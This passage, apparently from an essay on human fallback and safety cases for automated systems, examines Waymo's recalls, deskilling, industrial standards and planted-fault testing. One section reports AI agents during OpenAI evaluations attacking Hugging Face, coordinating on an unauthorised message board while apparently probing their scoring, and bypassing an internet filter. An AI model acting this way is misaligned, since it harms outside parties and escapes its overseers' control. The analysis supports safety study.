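The Santa Monica collision of 23 January 2026 required damage limitation on a much smaller scale. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and hurried across the road between two vehicles. A Waymo taxi hit her and stopped in its lane almost immediately. It moved to the kerb only after the remote assistant called 911, and stayed there until the police arrived.

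This order of events was better than the one in the Cruise crash. After a more serious injury, how much the call helped would depend on how quickly the assistant made it, and the preliminary findings don't include how long that took.

### Which skills do people lose?

Bainbridge's prediction that operators would lose manual skill seems plausible for long-haul pilots, who spend most of their working hours watching an autopilot. In the six months before the accident, the Air France copilot in the left-hand seat had flown 204 hours but made only nine landings. The pilot flying the plane had made 16 in 368 hours.

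The BEA attributes the excessive nose-up commands partly to shock and partly to a lack of practical training in flying by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft needs gentler handling. Lost practice alone therefore doesn't explain the accident, because the pilot had never properly learned this skill. More hours in the same job wouldn't have taught it to him, since the autopilot normally flies the aircraft at that height.

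Recent training can matter more than long experience with a particular machine. The first officer on US Airways 1549 had 37 hours on the Airbus A320, compared with the captain's 4,765, but he had qualified on it two weeks earlier. He told investigators that his recent training was why he immediately recognised the kind of failure and could find the right checklist promptly.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

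*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) provides more evidence of a decline in manual flying skills. In the study, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots deviated more from the ideal path than short-haul pilots, who take off and land much more often. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

The two studies are compatible, because pilots may control an aircraft well enough by hand and still be less precise than they would be with more practice. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that thinking skills are more fragile than hand-flying skills, and the crew of Air France 447 needed thinking skills to recognise a failed instrument. But neither study followed the same pilots for years while their skills faded, so the evidence suggests which skills are weakest in pilots who use a lot of automation but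 is less conclusive about which decay fastest.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software before and after doctors started using it routinely.

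They compared such examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. The detection rate therefore fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could have been small or very large.

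The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Doctors performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first, so they may have been more tired or hurried. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't fully correct for. And a fall within three months might reflect a change in attention more than a loss of skill, with doctors waiting for a marker that never appeared. A change in attention would be easier to reverse.

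Colonoscopy is also a detection task, so these results aren't direct evidence about restarting a power network or flying an aircraft out of a stall. They do concern people working without a tool they have become used to. If the effect is real, hospitals can't assume that doctors who lose the software will immediately perform as well as they did before they started using it.

### A proposal for 72 hours without AI

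One AI safety proposal is to test whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with its current staff. The proposal is based mainly on analogies with aviation and other automated work, and includes no test results.

The proposal applies the idea to a chemical plant in which AI recommends settings and sorts alarms. Without the AI, separate safety equipment can still shut the plant down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. The operators keep their ordinary displays, alarms and written procedures, but lose the recommended settings and the summary of how close each part of the plant is to its limits.

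The institution would measure how long its staff took to bring the plant under stable manual control, perhaps with a target of 30 minutes. It would also record how many errors staff made when working without AI, and what share of staff had practised doing so. When the AI was restored after a failure, it would at first only make recommendations, so that staff could compare them with their own decisions.

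In a hypothetical exercise, the AI that helps run a distillation column begins to recommend increasingly aggressive settings, and the operators switch it off. They expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes considerably longer because they have to work out normal settings that the AI used to supply and coordinate with neighbouring units. One junior operator has never run the column without the software and has only seen the procedure in training slides. A real exercise could reveal such gaps before an accident did.

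If a company ran a test like this 20 times and counted the failures, it would have a success rate for a known set of conditions, which famous rescues can't provide. The rate would still be too high if the staff knew when the AI would become unavailable. In the simulator, pilots who expected to lose both engines reached a runway in about half of their attempts, but the one attempt with a realistic delay failed.

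The 72-hour figure is also somewhat arbitrary. A hospital might need to manage without its AI for weeks after a cyberattack. A plant could pass the 72-hour test by relying on a second shift of experts who would arrive too late if the first ten minutes were dangerous, so it would make sense to measure the first minutes separately. Switching the AI off cleanly also tests only one kind of failure. The crew of Air France 447 lost their autopilot suddenly, but they also had to decide which of the remaining instruments to believe.

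## Does investigating one failure prevent the next?

The 13 crews who flew through a loss of airspeed readings did not need to know its cause, but whatever had blocked their probes could still endanger the next flight. Post-incident diagnosis aims to remove that danger. It suits people better than monitoring does, because investigators know that something has happened and usually have days or months to think about it. But they start only after a failure, and they may fix the wrong thing.

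### From surprise to safeguard

Once an engineer has traced the collapse of the warehouse rack to the forklift, the company can respond in three ways. It can add rack damage to the shield's model and fit each rack with a tilt sensor, so that the shield can distinguish a bent rack from a sound one. It can add a bent rack to the tests that every new version of the software must pass. Or it can change the operating limits, so that no robot loads a rack that a forklift has hit until someone has inspected it. A new limit is the quickest because it needs no new software, but it relies on forklift drivers to report every bump.

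If the change works, safety no longer depends on someone happening to look up at 14:25. The company can also copy the change to every warehouse it runs, whereas an alert supervisor protects only one. Getting that far takes five steps, and the investigation can fail at any of them.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the event | Nothing breaks, so nobody reports it |
| The data survive | The system never recorded what mattered, or has overwritten it |
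| Investigators find the cause | They stop at the first fault that fits |
| The fix covers the whole class of hazard | It blocks only the route that led to this accident |
| Someone verifies the fix | The event is so rare that a quiet month proves little |

For Air France 447, the second step alone took almost two years, because the flight recorders were at the bottom of the Atlantic. Waymo's cars record a great deal and the company owns them all, so it can find data and install new software within weeks. Even so, two problems came back after Waymo thought it had fixed them.

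### School buses

The first problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo designed the cars to keep out of the way of certain vehicles, including public and school buses. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it or another such vehicle. They drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

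Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then passed it. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a school bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from a media report. It opened the federal investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), where it reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had very probably done this before.

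In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were illegally passing school buses more often, found the fault and wrote a fix. All 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo believed that its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told it about the software changes. Some of these cars may still have been waiting for the update. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools when children were arriving or leaving, and Waymo refused, according to Shepardson's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*.

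More cases followed in January 2026, including the one in which a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. NHTSA's reason for its November 2026 inquiry into the recall was that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times.

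### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. At the launch, a Waymo engineering director noted that construction and police activity can differ on freeways, and that collisions there are more severe (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The company had therefore foreseen the hazard in general terms, but its cars still didn't reliably recognise a closed lane.

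The timeline combines Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with two press accounts of a later recall: Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

| 2026 | On the road | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incursions in Phoenix, past signs that closed the ramps | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
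| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| June | | Waymo recalls 3,871 cars, updates them between 16 and 29 June, and begins to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo tightens its operating limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter a construction zone marked with cones | Waymo adds further limits on 10 and 11 November |
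| 11 November | | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | | Waymo files a new recall, which covers 4,488 cars |

Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to freeways to July, a little later than Waymo does.

In June, Waymo identified two causes: some cars hadn't recognised the construction zone, and some had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more scope to help a car that had already entered a construction zone, in case the update didn't keep every car out.

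Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the new incursions included three cars that drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to overtake a police *traffic break*, in which patrol cars weave across all lanes to slow everyone behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

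California's motor vehicle department called Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the department's statement that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. The department will review the ban once Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

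Waymo had tightened its operating limits three days before the failure on 9 November. A limit that keeps cars away from closures works only if the company knows where the closures are. Keeping cars off freeways altogether is much easier to check, but it removes a service that people were using. Rivers compares this with Waymo's response to flooded roads. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) concerns that earlier recall of 3,791 cars, in which Waymo also began by restricting where the cars could go.

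Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, for a much more narrowly diagnosed fault. On 8 May, a police officer directing traffic had signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle it hadn't been able to see. Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain the officer's signal once the officer was out of view. (Uber's car in Tempe lost track of the pedestrian's earlier positions in a similar way.) Waymo finished installing the correction on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo has linked no other crash to this fault.

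### Did the fixes fail?

When a problem comes back after a fix, the fix may not have worked. It may also have worked on the variant that engineers studied but not on others, or it may have made the problem rarer per mile while the fleet drove more miles.

In the school bus cases, there is good evidence that the fix was too narrow. The November 2025 correction stopped cars from driving on when they calculated that they were in the way. On 12 January, the car stopped, sent a question and drove on because of the answer, so the correction could have worked perfectly and still not prevented this case. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the August release, the last on 14 November, three days before it finished installing the correction. That is consistent with a successful repair of one fault, although Waymo filed the report less than four weeks after finishing the installation.

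Most violations came after the fix, but this is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. Waymo's faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the period since then is about a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars illegally passed 20 school buses in those nine weeks and 30 in the following 36 weeks of term. Then 60 per cent of the violations came after the fix, although the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.8. If the fleet also grew, the rate per mile fell further. The fleet would still illegally pass a stopped school bus nearly once a week on average.

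The freeway figures look worse for the fix. Waymo's filing lists 13 incursions in roughly the first six months of freeway service, and the later recall lists 11 between the return to freeways and 9 November, about four and a half months. That is 2.2 a month before the update and 2.4 a month after it. If the cars drove twice as many freeway miles a month in the second period, incursions per mile fell by more than 40 per cent; if their monthly mileage stayed the same, there was no improvement at all. Nobody can settle this without knowing the mileage and how many closures the cars handled correctly. (Such a correction can matter a great deal. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, even though its crash rate per mile is falling.)

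The closures were also marked differently. Cars passed signs in April and cones in May, and the traffic break had neither. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is partly social behaviour, and that engineers will have to encounter and solve its unwritten conventions one at a time. That fits the traffic break but not the incursions of 9 November, when cars drove into a zone marked with cones, as they had in May. The June update was meant to improve recognition of such zones, so for these cars it either failed or was too unreliable. On the public evidence, the freeway fix was too narrow and incomplete, and its effect on the rate of incursions is unknown.

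### How many quiet days prove a fix?

A rare failure makes it easy to mistake luck for a repair. Suppose that a car goes wrong at one closure in 1,000, and that after an update the fleet passes 500 closures without trouble. If the update had done nothing, the chance of such a clean run would still be

$$0.999^{500}\approx 0.61.$$

The fleet has to pass about 3,000 closures without a failure to bring that chance below 5 per cent. In general, if the old failure rate was $p$, it takes about $3/p$ encounters without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate has fallen at all.

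Those encounters also have to be independent. All 13 spring incursions that Waymo listed happened on three days, presumably because cars with the same software make the same mistake at the same cones. An engineer therefore learns little more from a hundred cars passing one well-marked closure than from a single car. Waymo began its return to freeways nine days after it started installing the update. Simulations and test drives can add many more encounters, but they include only the closures that somebody thought of.

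The researchers who retrained the guard in the Atari game Road Runner had a much easier job, because they could let the agent play millions more frames of the same game in which it had found the trick and count the deaths.

### Wind shear

In commercial aviation, diagnosis clearly seems to have made accidents caused by *wind shear* rarer. Wind shear is a sudden change in the wind over a short distance. Its most dangerous form for an airliner is a *microburst*, a column of sinking air that spreads out when it reaches the ground. An aircraft that flies through one near the runway first meets a headwind, which gives it extra lift. Seconds later it meets a tailwind and loses that lift, when it may be too low to recover.

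In June 1975, Eastern Air Lines Flight 66 crashed in a thunderstorm while landing in New York. The meteorologist Ted Fujita studied the accident and concluded that a strong local downdraught had brought the aircraft down. Many of his colleagues at first doubted that such downdraughts occurred. In 1985, a downdraught of this kind, called a microburst, caused the crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 191 at Dallas. In 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration required airliners to carry equipment that warns of wind shear, the sudden change in wind that microbursts cause. Airports also installed better weather radar, and airlines trained pilots to escape wind shear.

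By a widely cited count, wind shear caused or contributed to 26 major airline accidents in the United States between 1964 and 1985, which killed 620 people. Since 1995 there has been about one such accident every ten years, down from about 1.2 a year, although airlines now fly far more. Nobody can say how much the warning equipment, the radar and the training each contributed to the fall, but all three followed from the same diagnosis.

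The weather hazard had been diagnosed correctly, but the fix took about two decades, and the warning equipment itself needed correcting. In 1994, USAir Flight 1016 flew into a microburst at Charlotte and 37 people died. The aircraft had a wind-shear warning system, but investigators found that its software had failed to give an alert.

Wind shear suited this kind of learning because every case involves the same physical quantity, which instruments can measure. No such quantity identifies a closed lane. People can close a lane with a sign, a row of cones or a patrol car that swerves across it, and the common element is their intention that nobody drive there.

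### AI agents that attacked an outside company

People usually noticed the failures of Waymo's cars quickly, because a taxi driving through roadworks is easy to see. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with software tools, can fail without anyone seeing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking ability. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

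The victim therefore knew about the break-in before OpenAI knew that it had caused the attack. By the time OpenAI acted, the break-in had been over for a week, so containing the agents could prevent another attack but couldn't reduce the harm from this one. OpenAI's staff mainly helped diagnose the attack and contributed almost nothing to catching it before harm or limiting the damage.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, and were less interested in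 stealing the answers.

These findings aren't obvious from the break-in itself, and they affect what a fix has to cover. If the agents had been looking only for the answers, OpenAI could have responded by storing those somewhere safer, but that wouldn't stop agents that are trying to find out how the scoring works. The message board matters even more, because a safety argument that considers one isolated agent at a time doesn't apply to hundreds of agents working together.

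The 70,000 messages and files also gave investigators unusually rich data, whereas nobody had a comparable record of what the Cruise taxi's remote team saw. But messages are better evidence of what agents did, and when, than of why, because an agent's written reasoning may not match the real causes of its behaviour. METR was therefore right to write cautiously about motives.

Two other incidents in 2026 also tested how soon OpenAI noticed.

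| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Agents access a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme | June | August |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July |
| An agent in training gets round a restriction on internet access | 20 September | By 25 September at the latest |

The Medicare case took at least a month to come to light, so an evaluation of OpenAI's safeguards made on 1 July would have counted June as a month without incident. This is a second reason to distrust clean records, since an undetected failure leaves the same record as a successful fix.

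OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. About three weeks later, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

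As with Waymo's cars, the recurrence has more than one possible explanation. In both cases agents reached systems outside the environment meant to contain them, so whatever OpenAI changed over the summer did not prevent all such escapes. But asking a chatbot questions is much less serious than attacking a company, and the earlier investigation may have helped OpenAI respond faster. To tell whether escapes have become rarer, we would need to know how many runs there were and how many escapes went undetected.

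### When nobody can afford the first failure

Diagnosis needs something to diagnose. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from its closed-lane incidents, so its engineers could learn from failures that had hurt nobody. This was partly luck. Suppose that one incursion in 100 hits a road worker. In 24 incursions, the number that Waymo's two freeway recalls list, the chance of at least one such collision is

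$$1-0.99^{24}\approx 0.21.$$

Relying on investigation after a failure is reasonable if one failure does limited damage and the operator can stop the other machines before they repeat it, as with a wrongly addressed parcel. It is also reasonable if milder failures usually come first and someone notices them, as when cars enter empty closed lanes before one enters a closed lane with workers in it.

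Relying on investigation after a failure is unacceptable if the first failure could kill many people or spread too widely to undo. Investigating can't reduce that first loss, and in the extreme case that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider, nobody survives to investigate. A designer who can't rule out such a failure has to prevent it without experience of an earlier one, by planting hazards in tests, limiting what the system can reach, or not running it.

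Warnings from milder failures also lose their value if they arrive late. OpenAI took weeks to learn that its agents had entered the Medicare portal, and with a delay that long, a serious failure may come before anyone has investigated the mild one. California's regulator, by contrast, acted within a week of the freeway incursion near Burlingame, although no one had been injured.

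## How much can a safety case count on a person?

Before its cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that they detect and respond to construction zones. A *safety case* is an argument of this kind, made in advance and backed by evidence. Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition: a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. If the design relies on a human fallback, the designers have to state in the safety case what that person will do and how often they will succeed. Several industries have rules, most of them strict, about how much a designer may assume.

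### Operators and alarms

Chemical and fuel companies often use *layer-of-protection analysis*. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous event would start and multiply this by the chance that each independent protection fails. In an invented example, a fault lets a petrol tank fill past its limit once in ten years, an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100, and an operator who hears a separate alarm fails one time in ten. The expected number of overflows a year is

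$$0.1\times 0.01\times 0.1 = 0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000 years. Without the operator it would be one in 1,000 years, so the operator contributes a *risk reduction factor* of 10.

A factor of 10 is also roughly the most a company may claim without extra work. The guidance to the first edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, allows a factor of up to 10 for an operator who acts on an alarm (IEC, 2003). If a company claims more, the whole chain has to meet the standard, including the sensor, the alarm display, the human response and the equipment the operator uses. According to *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a summary by the consultancy Primatech, under the 2016 edition a company should carry out a human reliability analysis if it claims more than a factor of 10 for an operator's action.

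*Control systems*, older guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives similar figures. In a well-designed system, an operator typically fails to act correctly one time in 10. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one time in 100.

These figures come with conditions that an out-of-model hazard can't meet, because nobody can write a procedure for a hazard they haven't foreseen. IEC requires a documented response to the alarm, enough time to carry it out, and training. HSE passes on industry advice that the response to a safety alarm should be "simple, obvious and invariant".

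One set of rules also covers people who notice a hazard without an alarm. After a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed in 2005 and the vapour exploded, the industry and its regulators produced *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which distinguishes operators who detect an overflow from operators who respond to one. A company gets no credit for "occasional and ad hoc" checks. Scheduled checks are more likely to detect an overflow, and a company that relies on them should set them out in a formal procedure and verify that they happen. By this standard, a warehouse could claim some credit for a worker who inspects the racks every ten minutes, but none for a packer who might happen to notice a problem.

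The guidance also warns that detection can put more people in danger. Someone who smells petrol knows that something is wrong but not where the leak is. If the site's procedures send staff to look for it, more of them may be near the vapour cloud when it ignites.

### Half an hour without help

Nuclear safety analysis often limits how soon a person can be assumed to act, rather than how often they can be assumed to succeed. The British regulator's Safety Assessment Principles (2014 edition) expect automatic systems to deal with fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. The safety analysis for the EPR, a French-designed reactor, assumes that operators take no action from the control room until 30 minutes after they receive the first significant information, and no action elsewhere in the plant until an hour after.

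Operators may act within the first half hour, but the safety case can't depend on it. This *grace period* gives them time to diagnose the problem, which the crew of Air France 447 did not have. It starts when the operators receive information, so the safety case can't count on them to notice a failure that produces no signal. The plant must also stay safe without them for that half hour, which few moving machines can do.

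### Why driver controllability may not carry over

ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, is the standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. It classifies each hazardous event by its *controllability*, the ability of drivers or other road users to avoid harm. In class C1, at least 99 per cent of those people can usually avoid harm. In C2 it is at least 90 per cent, and in C3 less than 90 per cent.

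Developers combine this class with the severity of the possible harm and the likelihood of being in a situation where the fault is dangerous to determine an integrity level. Levels run from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development, though some combinations need only ordinary quality management. For the most severe harm in the most common situations, C3 leads to level D, C2 to C and C1 to B. If developers overestimate drivers' ability to avoid harm, they will build the part to a lower standard than it needs.

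This approach can count on a driver to respond even without an alarm. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, describes a limit on unwanted acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared above what the driver has asked for, lasting no longer than a second. Someone who is driving will feel the surge and lift their foot from the accelerator. Developers rely heavily on expert judgement to classify such events. There is some evidence that this works, since simulations of vehicle hazards in the CAST project correlated with experts' earlier desk-based assessments.

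But these assessments assume that the driver is in full control and aware of their surroundings. They also assume that a faulty system can usually switch itself off, because the driver will carry on without it. Monkhouse argues that automation undermines these assumptions. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the driver has to monitor the system and know when it will fail to brake hard enough. A driver who isn't operating the pedals also can't slow the car by lifting their foot off the accelerator.

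Lane-keeping assistance, which corrects the steering when the car drifts out of its lane, is an even clearer example. The car often drifts because the driver is distracted, so if the system fails and switches itself off at that moment, the person who has to take over has probably lost track of the road. Monkhouse also asks whether older controllability ratings still hold for other parts of the car. Losing power steering may be controllable for someone who is already steering, but less so for someone whose hands are in their lap. Adding automation can therefore invalidate the rating of an unchanged component.

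UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, relies less on the driver. The original version took effect in 2021 and allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, and a version in force since 2023 allows up to 130. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand* and must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. The car may start the manoeuvre immediately if it or the system has a severe failure.

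At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 360 metres in the ten seconds after a transition demand, and it has to keep driving itself meanwhile. The regulation also requires the system to check that the driver is available, from signs such as blinking or deliberate movement, but a driver who blinks may still be unprepared. In a driving-simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over from automation, so taking control within ten seconds doesn't mean controlling the car well. If the system doesn't detect its own failure, it won't issue a transition demand.

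| Rule | What the designer may assume | What prompts the person |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511, 2003 guidance and 2016 edition | Risk reduction by a factor of up to 10; more only with further evidence | An alarm |
| HSE | One failure in 10 typically, one in 100 at best | A demand for action, usually an alarm |
| *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* | At best a factor of 10 for an alarm through the ordinary control system; possibly some credit for scheduled checks | An alarm or a scheduled check |
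| EPR safety analysis | No help for 30 minutes from the control room, or 60 from elsewhere | The first significant information |
| ISO 26262, 2011 and 2018 editions | C1: at least 99%; C2: at least 90%; C3: less than 90% | The car's behaviour or a warning |
| UN Regulation 157, 2021 and 2023 versions | The driver may take over; the car copes if they don't | A transition demand |

The EU AI Act requires that an overseer be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state. This requirement is also testable, but the Act sets no time limit, so a designer has to choose one.

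Of these rules, only ISO 26262 readily credits a person who notices a fault unprompted, and it was written with an active driver in mind. None of them provides a ready-made figure for a supervisor noticing that a shielded agent is about to do something dangerous that its model doesn't classify as dangerous. Anyone who claims such a figure needs their own evidence.

### A separate claim for each job

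Many safety arguments rely only on the claim that "a human is in the loop". This claim seems hard to disprove unless no one is there. It was true of the Uber car in Tempe, where the operator was watching a television show, and of the Waymo taxi in Austin, where the assistant gave the wrong answer.

A useful claim about a person includes what prompts them to act, how long they have, what counts as success and the evidence for the claim. The warehouse would need at least four such claims. The table's times for damage limitation and diagnosis are invented targets.

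| Role | Trigger | Time budget | Success criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection before harm | A shelf visibly sags, with no alarm | 11 minutes, including the wait for the next inspection | The robot stops with its pallet clear of the rack | Planted faults on ordinary shifts |
| Damage limitation | The rack collapses | 1 minute to halt the other robots, 3 to reach anyone hurt | No second collision; first aid has begun | Surprise drills with staff who have just missed a hazard |
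| Manual recovery | The robots have stopped and the aisle is closed | 2½ hours | Urgent orders leave the building by hand truck | Exercises with the staff who are normally on duty |
| Post-incident diagnosis | Any collapse or unexplained stop | Before a robot loads a similar rack again | Engineers can explain the failure, and the fix also covers other damaged racks | Checks that the records survive; tests of the fix on several kinds of damage |

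Evidence for one claim about human fallback doesn't support the others. A company that has restarted its warehouse by hand ten times has shown that it can recover from a stoppage, but not that anyone would notice a sagging shelf before it collapsed.

The time budget also has to start when the person can first see a problem. The second edition of IEC 61511 defines the *process safety time* as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if nothing intervenes. Primatech notes that this is a property of the process alone. In the warehouse, the equivalent would be the 32 minutes from the forklift's bump to the collapse. But there is nothing to see for the first 20 minutes, so the person has only 11 minutes before the robot lets go of the pallet.

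Those 11 minutes have to cover several steps. Monkhouse describes a model by Hollnagel and Woods that separates the time to evaluate an event, $T_E$, the time to select an action, $T_S$, and the time to perform it, $T_P$. If the worker also has to wait for the next inspection, $T_W$, they succeed only if

$$T_W+T_E+T_S+T_P\le T_A,$$

where $T_A$ is the time available. Suppose that recognising the damage, deciding what to do and stopping the robot take three minutes in total. A worker who inspects the rack every ten minutes is certain to pass before 14:31, but they have to pass by 14:28 to succeed. The chance of that is 80 per cent, even if they never overlook a sagging shelf. An inspection every eight minutes would remove this particular limit.

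The success criterion should describe the state of the system, since a person can act without achieving anything. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) treats the transfer of control between machine and person as a hazard in itself. At the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in 2010, staff did not complete the transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual control, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. A claim that "the operator took over" could have hidden the incomplete transfer. The paper lists other ways a transfer can fail. For example, the machine may signal too late that it needs help, or the person may take over before they understand what is happening.

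A damage-limitation claim also needs to specify which damage it covers. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* explains that a wall around a petrol tank may keep a spill out of the groundwater but won't stop a vapour cloud from forming. Similarly, an alarm and an evacuation plan may protect one individual effectively but everyone on the site only partly.

These claims also need a place in the wider safety case. Hawkins and colleagues divide the main argument into a claim about operation within the conditions defined for the system and a claim about operation outside them. The claim for detection before harm has to appear under both, not only the second, because the bent rack is in an ordinary aisle on an ordinary afternoon, which is within the defined conditions.

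### Testing with planted faults

A company can measure how well a person detects faults by planting some that they don't expect. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A warehouse could install a replica of a bent foot on a rack that holds only empty boxes, with a second person ready to stop the robot. The test has to take place during normal work, because if the supervisor knows it is test day, the test measures how well they search when they know there is something to find.

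Suppose that the person misses a fraction $p$ of the planted faults and that the trials are independent. The chance that they catch all of $n$ faults is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

To support a miss rate below $p$ at 95 per cent confidence, a clean run has to be so long that it would happen at most 5 per cent of the time if the true miss rate were $p$. This means that

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

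For a miss rate of 10 per cent, the result is 28.4, so the company needs 29 trials without a miss. For 1 per cent, the result is 298.1, so it needs 299. At one planted fault a fortnight, 29 trials take just over a year and 299 take eleven and a half years. Planting faults more often would save time, but it would make faults less surprising and probably keep the supervisor more alert than usual.

A single miss doesn't show that the person is poor at the job. Someone who misses only 5 per cent of faults has a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row. If the company decides in advance to allow one miss, it needs 46 trials to support a claim that the miss rate is below 10 per cent, or 473 to support a claim that it is below 1 per cent. It must not keep testing until it gets a clean run of 29.

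ISO 26262 is more lenient. For class C2, its guidance accepts a test in which all 20 drivers succeed, and says that this proves 85 per cent controllability at 95 per cent confidence. That is less than the 90 per cent in the definition of C2. For C1, the guidance says that a test might not be feasible because it would need a huge number of drivers, as the calculation above shows.

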